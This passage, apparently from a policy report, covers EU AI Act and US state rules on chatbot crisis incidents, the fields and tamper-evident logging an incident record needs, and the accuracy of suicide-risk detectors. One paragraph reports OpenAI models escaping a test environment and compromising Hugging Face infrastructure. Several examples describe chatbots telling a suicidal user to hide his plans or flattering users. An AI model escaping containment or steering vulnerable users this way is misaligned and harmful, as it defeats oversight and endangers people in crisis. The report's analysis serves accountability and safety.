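The list includes emotion recognition systems, which Osborne Clarke's text defines as systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, that is, data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The software that scored the man with the debts looked for despair only in his written words, so it doesn't meet this definition.

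A voice companion designed to detect distress in a user's tone would plausibly be on the list, because it analyses the voice itself. If it only transcribed the speech and scored the text, it would not be on the list. The same company might therefore have to keep logs for its voice service but not for its text service, even though users confide the same things to both.

Annex III also covers systems intended to classify emergency calls, set priorities for dispatching emergency responders, or triage emergency patients. The ranking software in the woman's case is clearly covered. Software that moves urgent messages to the front of a suicide helpline's queue is harder to classify, because a helpline isn't an emergency service in the ordinary sense, though some of its callers are in immediate danger. A provider whose system is on the list can still conclude that the system poses no significant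 risk, if the system meets certain conditions. The provider must document that assessment, and authorities can ask to see it.

This entry probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that displays a crisis number, because the chatbot isn't sorting people for human help. That could change if the operator brought crisis responders into flagged chats, as Moore and colleagues suggest. A system that ranked those chats for the responders would look much more like triage. An operator that built a better handoff could therefore take on logging duties that don't apply to one that only shows a phone number.

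The medical device route covers apps whose makers intend them to diagnose or treat an illness. EU device law requires an outside assessment for most such software, and this requirement makes the software high-risk from August 2028. An app advertised as a treatment for depression would usually qualify, but one advertised as a friend for lonely people would not, even if depressed people use both in the same way.

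Yet this route produces few incident reports under the AI Act, because Article 73 requires reports for medical devices only when fundamental-rights obligations are breached. Deaths are reported through the separate vigilance system for devices. The logging duties in Articles 12 and 19 might also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements, including these two articles.

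Ordinary companion apps and general-purpose chatbots are most likely not high-risk under the AI Act. The act bans some practices whatever the risk class, including exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways that cause significant harm, but the ban doesn't require anyone to keep records. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the areas already listed, such as education, employment and essential services. Companionship is not among them, so adding it would probably take new legislation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that members of the act's Advisory Forum discussed AI companions in November as a possible topic for their advice.

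### When a death follows a conversation

Some chatbots will still be high-risk, such as the voice companion that listens for distress. Suppose a 20-year-old man talks to one every evening for two months. He tells it that he is thinking of ending his life, it urges him to keep this from his family, and he dies by suicide. Whether the provider must report his death depends on how direct a causal link the rules require between the system and the death.

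Under the act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to health. The European Commission's draft treats a malfunction as a cause if, without it, the harm would not have happened as it did, or probably would not have happened. Its examples of indirect causes include a system that wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, which leads a doctor to miss an illness that would otherwise have been easy to find. The case of the woman whose message the software ranked too low closely fits this example. The law firm Latham & Watkins also reads the draft to mean that an indirect link is enough.

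The man's case is harder because suicide usually has several causes, and a provider could rarely establish that he would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently. But the provider doesn't have to establish this before reporting, because the duty to report a death arises on suspicion. A transcript in which the chatbot told a suicidal man to hide his plans from his family should be enough to raise that suspicion. If he had only asked it for recipes, there would be nothing to report. The draft gives little guidance on cases between these two, such as one in which the chatbot gave him the crisis number every time he mentioned suicide and then kept chatting for hours.

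The provider might also argue that nothing went wrong with the system. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as stated in its technical documentation. A crisis message that failed to appear is a malfunction, but it is harder to apply either definition to a companion that agreed with the man because its maker had designed it to be agreeable. This gap seems serious because some of the worst conversations may come from chatbots that work as designed.

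The draft also excludes harm caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use", but it covers misuse that a provider could reasonably foresee. A company would have difficulty arguing that confiding in a chatbot is unexpected, because so many people already do it.

Under the draft, harm short of death can also count, including psychological disease serious enough to impair day-to-day functioning. If a user lost his job because of delusions, and the provider saw a reasonable likelihood that the chatbot had contributed, the provider would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it.

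This assumes that the text still exists when the provider learns of the death. If it doesn't, the required logs might show only when the man talked and how the system rated his voice, which is a poor basis for judging the cause. The draft isn't binding, and the final wording may differ. Freshfields reports that the Commission opened it for comment on 26 September 2025.

### The largest models

Since August 2025, a separate reporting duty has applied to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which in practice means the largest models, including those behind the best-known chatbots. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The duty applies whether or not the chatbot is high-risk.

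The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, gives the details. A signatory must make its first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, followed by a final report. The company must describe the chain of events, the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced those outputs, and any related patterns it has noticed, such as near misses. It must keep this documentation for at least five years.

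This is much closer to a full incident record than anything in Article 12, but it may not cover a suicide. The definition of a serious incident includes any death that an AI system indirectly leads to, so a company that makes both the model and the chatbot could owe a report. But the duty is part of a set of rules about society-wide risks, and a company may argue that those rules don't cover one person's conversation. The maker of a companion app built on somebody else's model has no such duty, and the model's maker may never hear of the death.

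So far, attention has been on incidents that don't involve conversations with vulnerable users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report that incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, how these affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. None of the questions Uuk lists is about conversations with vulnerable users.

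The Digital Omnibus also lets the AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain any data it considers necessary to check their compliance with the act, a power that could matter more for those conversations. The office now has sole charge of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Its retention orders aren't limited to high-risk systems, so it could require a company to preserve transcripts while it investigates whether a chatbot exploited children's vulnerabilities. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

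## What should the record of one incident contain?

An incident record should allow someone who wasn't there to work out what happened, what the operator did about it and how long each step took. None of the laws described so far lists the fields this requires for a conversation with a chatbot. Suppose a 15-year-old boy is talking to a companion chatbot, and his mother has a parent account linked to his. The operator's records give six times:

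- 22:14:05: The boy writes that he doesn't want to be alive.
- 22:31:40: The operator's classifier, software that scores messages for risk, flags the conversation.
- 22:31:42: A card appears with a crisis line's number and a link to its chat service.
- 22:33:10: The boy presses the link.
- 22:41:00: A reviewer on the operator's staff opens the conversation.
- 22:49:00: The reviewer tells his mother.

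### Timing

Subtracting one time from another gives the intervals in the table. A long interval points to a particular kind of failure.

| Interval | Length | Failure that a long interval can expose |
|---|---|---|
| First risk statement to flag (detection delay) | 17 min 35 s | The classifier missed the statement or ran late |
| Flag to hotline card | 2 s | The crisis message was slow or broken |
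| Card to link pressed | 1 min 28 s | The card was hard to notice or use |
| Flag to review | 9 min 20 s | Too few reviewers were on duty, or the alert reached nobody |
| Review to parent told | 8 min | The reviewer lacked contact details or clear rules |
| First risk statement to parent told | 34 min 55 s | The response as a whole was too slow |

Half of the 34 minutes and 55 seconds had passed before the flag, and the chatbot had kept talking to the boy as usual. If the operator measured its response time from the flag, it would still report only two seconds.

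A count of referrals leaves out all of this. Under California's SB 243, the operator would add one to its yearly total, and would do the same if the card had appeared at 22:14:07, or if the boy had ignored it and no reviewer had looked.

The start of the detection delay depends on human judgement. The event log automatically records that a message arrived at 22:14:05, but a person has to decide afterwards whether it was the first risk statement. Another reviewer might choose a message from 21:50:00, in which the boy wrote that nobody would notice if he disappeared. The delay would be 41 minutes and 40 seconds. The record should therefore mark the chosen message and name the person who chose it. An operator that saves text only from the flag onward can't calculate a detection delay.

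Real delays can be far longer. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, studied the first 129 days of jAImes, a chatbot that a German patient foundation offers to the public. One user expressed explicit suicidal thoughts, but the chatbot's emergency response did not start. The team discovered this only after the 129 days, when it ran an automated check on all 2,035 conversations. It immediately strengthened the crisis protocol, but it couldn't contact the user because the service kept no direct identifiers.

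### Trigger

The six times show that the flag came late but not why. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The classifier gave the 22:14:05 message 0.62, below the threshold of 0.80, and only a later message scored high enough.
- The classifier had stopped working for a while and never scored the message.
- The message waited in a queue for 17 minutes before the classifier scored it.

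The operator would need a better classifier or a lower threshold in the first case, an alarm for stopped software in the second, and more computing capacity in the third. To tell the three cases apart, the operator has to keep scores that fell below the threshold and log both when each message arrived and when the classifier scored it.

The trigger field should contain the passage that set off the flag, the version of the classifier or rule, the score, and the threshold in force at the time. Suppose a message scored 0.75 and was not flagged because the threshold was higher, and the operator lowered the threshold to 0.70 the following week. An investigator who checks only the current setting will think the software malfunctioned, although it worked as configured.

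Some triggers combine several events. California's AB 1988 would make a chatbot stop replying after a user's second "credible crisis expression" within 72 hours. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of the April text, operators would have to identify these expressions from context, not by keywords alone. A record of such a pause would need to include the first expression and its time.

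The flagged passage alone rarely shows how a conversation went wrong. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users and found that the chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, most steeply with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis. It built up gradually in some conversations, but in others appeared soon after the first exchange and persisted. Real users may behave differently from simulated ones, but the finding supports keeping the whole conversation that led up to a flag.

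### Outputs

The record should contain the chatbot's exact replies, especially those between 22:14:05 and 22:31:40. A summary such as "the chatbot was supportive" would not settle a dispute about whether it encouraged the boy to hide his feelings from his mother. The operator should also keep refusals and any reply that a safety filter blocked or replaced, because what the model generated may differ from what the boy saw.

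To explain a reply, an investigator needs to know what input the model received. Besides the conversation, this usually includes system instructions (hidden text from the operator) and memory (notes saved from earlier conversations). Suppose the chatbot did discourage the boy from talking to his mother. The operator may have instructed it never to step out of its role as his best friend, or its memory may have contained a note that he doesn't trust his mother. If neither is true, the model itself is the most likely cause. Ezell and colleagues similarly distinguish causes in a system's design from causes in its context, and recommend logging each component's inputs and outputs separately so that investigators can test both.

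### Handoff

The boy's case has two handoffs, which the record should track separately. For the crisis line, the operator can enter "offered" at 22:31:42 and "accepted" at 22:33:10. After that the outcome is unknown, because pressing a link doesn't prove that a counsellor answered, and operators often have no way to find out.

Recording only that the mother was "told" is too vague, because the reviewer may have spoken to her, left a voicemail or sent a notification through the app. If she read the notification the next morning, 34 minutes and 55 seconds is only the time it took to send it. The record should include the method and whether she replied.

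It should also identify the service that the card offered, since a number for the wrong country is useless. It should include failed attempts to reach help, because otherwise a reviewer can't tell a broken link from a user who didn't want help. *Relic and Gumi* (2026), a paper on a companion agent, recommends that when the route to human help is unavailable, the system should give a response approved in advance and record the failure for human review. No crisis arose during the study, so this plan is untested.

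### Review

The record should state who decided to tell the boy's mother, and why. SB 1119 excuses operators from notifying a parent when doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, so the reviewer should note whether she considered that risk. Her explanation might also show how she spent the eight minutes, such as reading carefully or looking for a phone number.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests recording when someone detected a problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up they had to do. AB 1988 has narrower requirements. The version introduced in February would have required operators to document every credible crisis expression and every pause (BillTrack50, 2026). The committee's account of the April text mentions only the moderator's reasons for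 the action taken. The bill had reached the Senate by 21 May 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1988*, 2026).

Written reasons are hard to count, so a reviewer should add a code. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) uses four codes: proper escalation, under-escalation, over-escalation, and no escalation or failure. Under-escalation includes giving general resources to someone who needed a direct safety recommendation. The reviewer should code the boy's conversation as two separate periods, because there was no escalation for the first 17 minutes and arguably a proper one afterwards.

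The record should also keep the writer's opinion about causes separate from the facts. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail can establish the order of events but not whether one caused another.

### Replaying the conversation

The record should identify the exact version of the model, because investigators may want to feed the same conversation to the chatbot again to learn how readily it gives a harmful reply and whether a later fix works. A product name isn't enough, because companies change the model behind it. Ezell and colleagues recall that on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o overly flattering, and the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI. If a record from that week lists only "GPT-4o", investigators can't tell whether the user was talking to the flattering version.

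Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to give the exact model and system version. They also ask for settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and the random seed, a number that fixes those chance choices. Operators should log changes to each version and, in serious cases, give investigators access to the same version in the same computing environment, which they can't do if they have retired the old model.

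Some operators and researchers lose this information for good. *Multimodal data processing for affective perception in AI-supported developmental bibliotherapy* reports on a wellbeing chatbot in university libraries. The study's records didn't include the platform's name, the model version, the instructions, the safety-filter settings or whether any human was monitoring, so nobody could now use them to test how the chatbot would have answered a student in crisis.

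Even complete version data may not be enough to reproduce a reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which one model was sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. At the temperature setting used, zero, a model should always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), but this one gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

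The variation arises because a server processes several users' messages together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can produce a slightly different total. This can change the next word only when two options are almost tied, but once one word changes, the rest of the answer may change too. The reply the boy received at 22:20 could therefore have depended on how many other people were using the service.

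Recording the seed doesn't solve this, because a seed fixes the chance choices but not these numerical differences, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors also affect answers. The effect was greatest in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply, so an early rounding difference has longer to grow. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes batching as still a problem in November 2026.

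Operators can prevent the variation, but doing so slows the system down. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In its speed test, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Few operators would accept that delay in every conversation when only a small number are ever investigated.

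This is why the operator has to save the replies and can't count on regenerating them. For the same reason, a transcript can be accurate even if a replay doesn't reproduce it. Investigators can learn more by giving the model the conversation up to the disputed reply and running it many times. If the model discourages the boy from telling his mother in 30 of 1,000 runs, the fault is uncommon but real, and a million similar conversations would contain about 30,000 such replies. Investigators have to test one reply at a time, because the boy would have written something else if the chatbot had answered differently.

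### Protecting the record

An operator that expects blame has a motive to alter its records, and staff also make honest mistakes. Append-only storage deals with both by letting people add entries but not change or delete them. If the reviewer learns that the mother received only a voicemail at 22:49:00, the reviewer adds a correction and the original entry stays.

A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different code. In the system that Ojewale and colleagues built, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together:

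hash of entry 2 = H(entry 2, hash of entry 1)

If someone changes the time of the flag to 22:16:40, so that the detection delay appears to be under three minutes, the entry no longer matches its hash. If they recalculate that hash, the next entry no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

But someone with full control can recalculate the entire chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes an audit log for biosecurity screening software, acknowledges this weakness and adds that a person could cut off the end of the log unnoticed, because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. The remedy is to regularly give an outsider the latest hash and the number of entries.

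Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, go further and publish hashes on a public blockchain. Their system, designed for AI agents, detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party to trust. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough. A chatbot operator could store its hashes with an independent auditor, so a blockchain seems unnecessary here.

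No such method can guarantee a complete record. If the reviewer phones the mother and doesn't log the call, the chain will be intact even though the call is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder protects the events it receives but can't ensure that it receives all of them.

A log that nobody can delete from also appears to conflict with deleting a child's words after a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this conflict by storing the content separately, in encrypted form, and putting only its hash in the chain. An operator using this design could delete the boy's messages when the retention period ends and still show when the flag, the card and the review occurred.

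The operator should also log every time someone opens or exports the record, as in the entry for 22:41:00. Access logs discourage staff from reading a child's conversation out of curiosity. They can also show whether the reviewer opened the whole conversation or only the flagged message, though not whether she read it.

The intervals are accurate only if the clocks agree. If the server that displays the card runs three seconds slow, the log will show the card appearing before the flag. The clock on the boy's phone could be minutes off, so the operator should record the link press using the time its own server received the signal. Servers should synchronise with a common time source, and each entry should include the time zone, since 1:12 occurs twice on the night the clocks go back. Bindschaedler and colleagues also number every event, which preserves the order in which the recorder received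 them even if a clock is wrong.

### Where published templates disagree

The published proposals differ partly because they serve different purposes. Ezell and colleagues want to find the cause of a single incident, while Ojewale and colleagues want to hold organisations accountable throughout a model's life. The OECD framework by Perset and colleagues allows anyone to report an incident, and Oduro wants figures that a state attorney general can use.

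The sharpest disagreement is over how much text to log. Ezell and colleagues want complete logs by default, while Ojewale and colleagues say that logs should "favor metadata over raw text", and suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs with stricter access controls. For the boy's conversation, Ezell and colleagues have the better case, because nobody could have found the 22:14:05 statement in metadata. The argument for metadata is stronger for the many conversations that nobody flags.

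Proposals also differ on whether to log reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they reply. Ezell and colleagues want operators to keep them. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave them out because they vary between models and versions, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to log them. But a trace could show that the model had identified the boy as suicidal and stayed in character anyway, which is a different failure from missing the signs. Traces seem worth keeping for serious incidents where the contract allows it, but only as a clue, because, as Ezell and colleagues note, a written trace doesn't always match the reasoning that produced the reply.

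Perset and colleagues list 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the system's name and version, and the steps to reproduce the incident are optional. Leaving these optional makes sense for a form that the boy's mother might fill in, since she wouldn't know the version. The operator would know it, but could complete every mandatory field without giving any of the six times. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting schemes to make more criteria mandatory, and a form for operators should at least require the date and version.

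Of these lists, only Oduro's asks for the time to handoff, as an average or total across many cases. The term needs a definition, because the boy's time to handoff, measured from the flag, could be 2 seconds, 1 minute 30 seconds or 17 minutes 20 seconds, depending on whether the handoff is to the card, the link or his mother. Companies would presumably choose the first unless a regulator told them otherwise. Oduro also wants standard reports on chatbots that reinforce delusions, where there may be no single statement to measure from.

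None of these proposals has a field for how far a handoff got. *From model failure to system harm*, a proposal for healthcare, comes closest by including the user's response and the action that followed. It also includes, where possible, the number of people exposed to the system, so that investigators can calculate an incident rate.

The format matters as well as the choice of fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of coded fields with plain text searches on artificial data. When they looked for decisions by safety filters, every result from the coded fields was relevant, compared with only about one in 77 from the text search. An operator that records triggers and handoff outcomes in free-text notes will struggle to find similar cases later.

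### A minimum for small operators

A company with three employees could reasonably object that it can't do all of this. Staff would cost it much more than storage, because someone has to review flags late in the evening and someone has to keep very sensitive text secure. The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested added only 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event, so a million events would take up roughly half a gigabyte. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, recommends weighing the costs and benefits of each new type of log, and doing so would also help operators the act doesn't cover.

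The jAImes project's simple log recorded the time, the response time, the user's question, the final answer and any database output under a pseudonymous session code. The team kept the model, instructions and document collection unchanged for all 129 days, so one note of the versions covered every conversation. These records were enough to find the missed crisis and correct the protocol, but the team had no live monitoring that could have helped the user at the time.

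A workable compromise would be a short record for every flagged conversation and a fuller one for serious cases.

| Field | Minimum: every flagged conversation | Fuller: imminent danger, serious harm or death |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Passage, classifier or rule version, score, threshold | All scores in the conversation, with the time of each |
| Timing | Automatic times for messages, flag, response, review and handoff | First risk statement, marked by a reviewer, and all intervals |
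| Outputs | Full conversation, model version, version of the system instructions | Related earlier conversations, memory, blocked replies, settings, any reasoning traces |
| Handoff | What the system offered and the last known state | Every attempt, failure and confirmation |
| Review | Who decided what, with a code and a sentence of reasons | Evidence consulted, options rejected, follow-up |
| Integrity | Append-only storage, access log, synchronised clocks | Hash chain, with the latest hash held by an outsider |

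Software can fill in most of the minimum record automatically. A small operator that rents its model may not be able to get every setting from the supplier, but it can record the version it requested and the replies it received.

Which version of the form a company uses should depend on the danger to users, not the company's size. A three-person company whose companion app is popular with teenagers may see more crises than a large firm whose chatbot answers questions about software. If the small company can't afford to have anyone read a child's flagged conversation, a shorter form won't help much, because the company also has nobody to respond to the child.

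## How reliable are the triggers, and what do published counts show?

Most of the records described so far begin with an escalation trigger, so they cover only the people the software flagged. An operator can't tell from them how many people the software missed.

### Keywords, classifiers and context

The simplest trigger is a keyword rule, which fires when a message contains a phrase on a list, such as "kill myself". It takes little computing power, and the log can record which phrase matched. But it also fires on "I could kill myself for forgetting her birthday", and it would have missed the man who wrote that his family would be better off without him.

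A classifier learns from labelled examples and gives each message a score, so it can catch a remark like his. The operator has to choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more people at risk but also flags more who aren't. Some operators use two stages. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this setup in the mental health app Ash, where one model flags anything that might be relevant and a slower language model checks the result before the app shows a crisis banner.

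Contextual review considers a whole conversation, or several, instead of one message. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and later wrote only in that code. The classifier didn't flag the messages, but the model conducting the conversation recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

Context can also carry over between conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT uses them for a limited time if a serious concern comes up later. Such a note could have connected the man's remark at midnight with the one from nine days before. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, so a reviewer should check them against the original conversation.

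### What "evidence-based" could mean

California and some other states require operators to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would define such a method as one that empirical research has validated and scientists have tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of actual cases that a method flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

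The clinical tools it lists are the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), item 9 of the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) and SAFE-T. Patients answer item 9 by choosing one of four options for how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Someone chatting about his debts hasn't chosen an answer, so evidence that the item works on a form doesn't show that software can infer the answer from a chat.

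A chatbot could ask the questions once something had raised suspicion, but this wouldn't help people who never raised any. The operator could instead use a scale's categories to label what users write. It would then have to validate the software's labels, for example by comparing them with clinicians' labels on a sample of its conversations. The second approach seems closer to what Colorado needs, because the state's proposed accuracy figure depends on judging messages users have already written.

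Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings (*Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Future of Privacy Forum). The state laws require detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, which is easier. Prediction is hard even for professionals. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. A death after an unflagged conversation doesn't prove that the detector failed, because the person may have given no sign of risk in the chat.

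Clinicians can label conversations fairly consistently. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated how safely chatbots had handled each of 90 simulated conversations. Their agreement was 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. Clinicians agree less about timing. When at least two annotators in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* saw risk in a conversation, they placed its start at the same message only 61.3% of the time, so any detection delay that an operator reports has the same uncertainty.

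### How well detection works in tests

Detectors do well on single pieces of text. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), the filter had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide risk. *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment* reports a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 91% on artificial journal entries. However, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't report sensitivity and specificity at clinically meaningful thresholds.

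Models are worse at recognizing a crisis when people express it indirectly. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which used more than 2,000 messages from 12 datasets, found that models mostly responded well to explicit statements but missed the danger in some requests for information. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), which tested four models on conversations with caregivers, the models detected an average of 36.9% of explicit crisis signals and 13.8% of masked ones. Those scores came from a provisional automated judge, and the models are now old.

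Passive ideation, a wish to be dead without an intention to act, isn't always the hardest category to detect. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), which used examples labelled by clinicians, the best of nine open models caught about 90% of current passive ideation. For past passive ideation, six of the nine caught none and the other three caught a quarter. The test probably contained very few past cases, so the exact rates mean little, but the misses matter because a reviewer would want to know a person's history.

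Long conversations also cause problems for triggers. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write a 21-turn chat about everyday tasks, such as what to cook with an egg and some pasta. In nine scenarios, the user also gave five small signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time over the conversation. Two of the support workers judged how strong a response each scenario needed, and their judgments hardly changed when the signs were spread out.

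The models' responses changed much more. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, and in 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 68% to 59%. With spread-out signs, Grok 4.3 didn't acknowledge any distress in 57% of conversations.

The standard was strict, and GPT-5.5 still at least suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations. The researchers also tested the bare models, without the classifiers and hidden instructions that companies add to their products. But *TherapyProbe* (2026) found the same pattern in three chatbots that had passed tests with direct statements. All three failed when simulated users revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several messages.

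OpenAI reported in a May 2026 post that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in internal tests. The post doesn't give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

Tests of finished products have found problems too. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) submitted 14 written cases of suicidal thoughts to OpenAI's health service, each in 16 versions. The crisis banner appeared for only four of the 14 cases. For a patient with a specific method in mind, it appeared in all 16 versions, but when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, it appeared in none. ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours with or without those results, so a count of banners would have missed half of these 32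 responses.

Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI ran 960 simulated conversations with public chatbots (Liao, Lim and colleagues, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, 2026). Crisis-referral coverage was 5.4% for companion apps and 82.9% for general chatbots. A companion app could therefore publish a far lower referral count than a general chatbot even if its users were at least as distressed.

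Three Character.AI personas fully recognised the risk in 62–88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17–28% once the simulated user had a plan. The scoring explains some of this drop, because the risk didn't count as fully recognised if the chatbot missed a single message about a plan. Recognition also didn't guarantee a safe response. A log that recorded only detections would make Grok 4.3 look safe, because it recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

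Evidence from real users is rare. Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for Ash's maker, examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to research. A language model screened each conversation four times, and psychologists reviewed those that it flagged but Ash's own classifier had missed. They confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The language model and the classifier both flagged another 456 conversations. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed 15% of the real cases that the language model flagged (80 of 536). Ash's conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases, but a log that relied on the classifier would have omitted all 80.

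### Why most flags can be wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

At that rate, 1,500 of every million users are at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would catch 1,350 of them and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people.

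| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct (1,350 of 11,335). The detector wrongly flags only 1% of people who aren't at risk, but that group is so large that the false flags greatly outnumber the real cases.

This problem may not show up in test results. In the 2025 study of a safety filter, 87.5% of the suicide flags were correct, but the error counts imply that roughly one message in seven in the test set involved suicide risk. If only 1,500 users in a million were at risk, about 6% of flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

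The operator can improve this figure by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more people at risk. Suppose specificity rises to 99.9% and sensitivity falls to 70%. Colorado's proposed accuracy figure, the share of flags that are correct, would rise from 12% to about 51%, but the number of people at risk who go without a referral would rise from 150 to 450. A regulator should read the accuracy figure together with an estimate of missed cases.

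How many wrong flags are acceptable depends on what the system or operator does in response. An unnecessary helpline number is a minor inconvenience to a user, but an unnecessary call to a parent or the police can do harm. An operator could reasonably use a low threshold for showing the number and require human review before making a call.

The 0.15% estimate also depends on detection software. In the example, the software flags 1.13% of users when only 0.15% are at risk, so an analyst has to correct for its errors:

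true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%. But if the specificity were 98.9%, the true share for the same flags would be only 0.04%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point would have made the estimate about four times too high. OpenAI warns in its post that small differences in measurement can have a significant effect and that its figures may change materially, but it doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity behind the estimate.

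OpenAI's later posts don't update the rate. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February, which would mean about 1.35 million people a week at the October rate. Multiplying this by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people would appear in several weeks.

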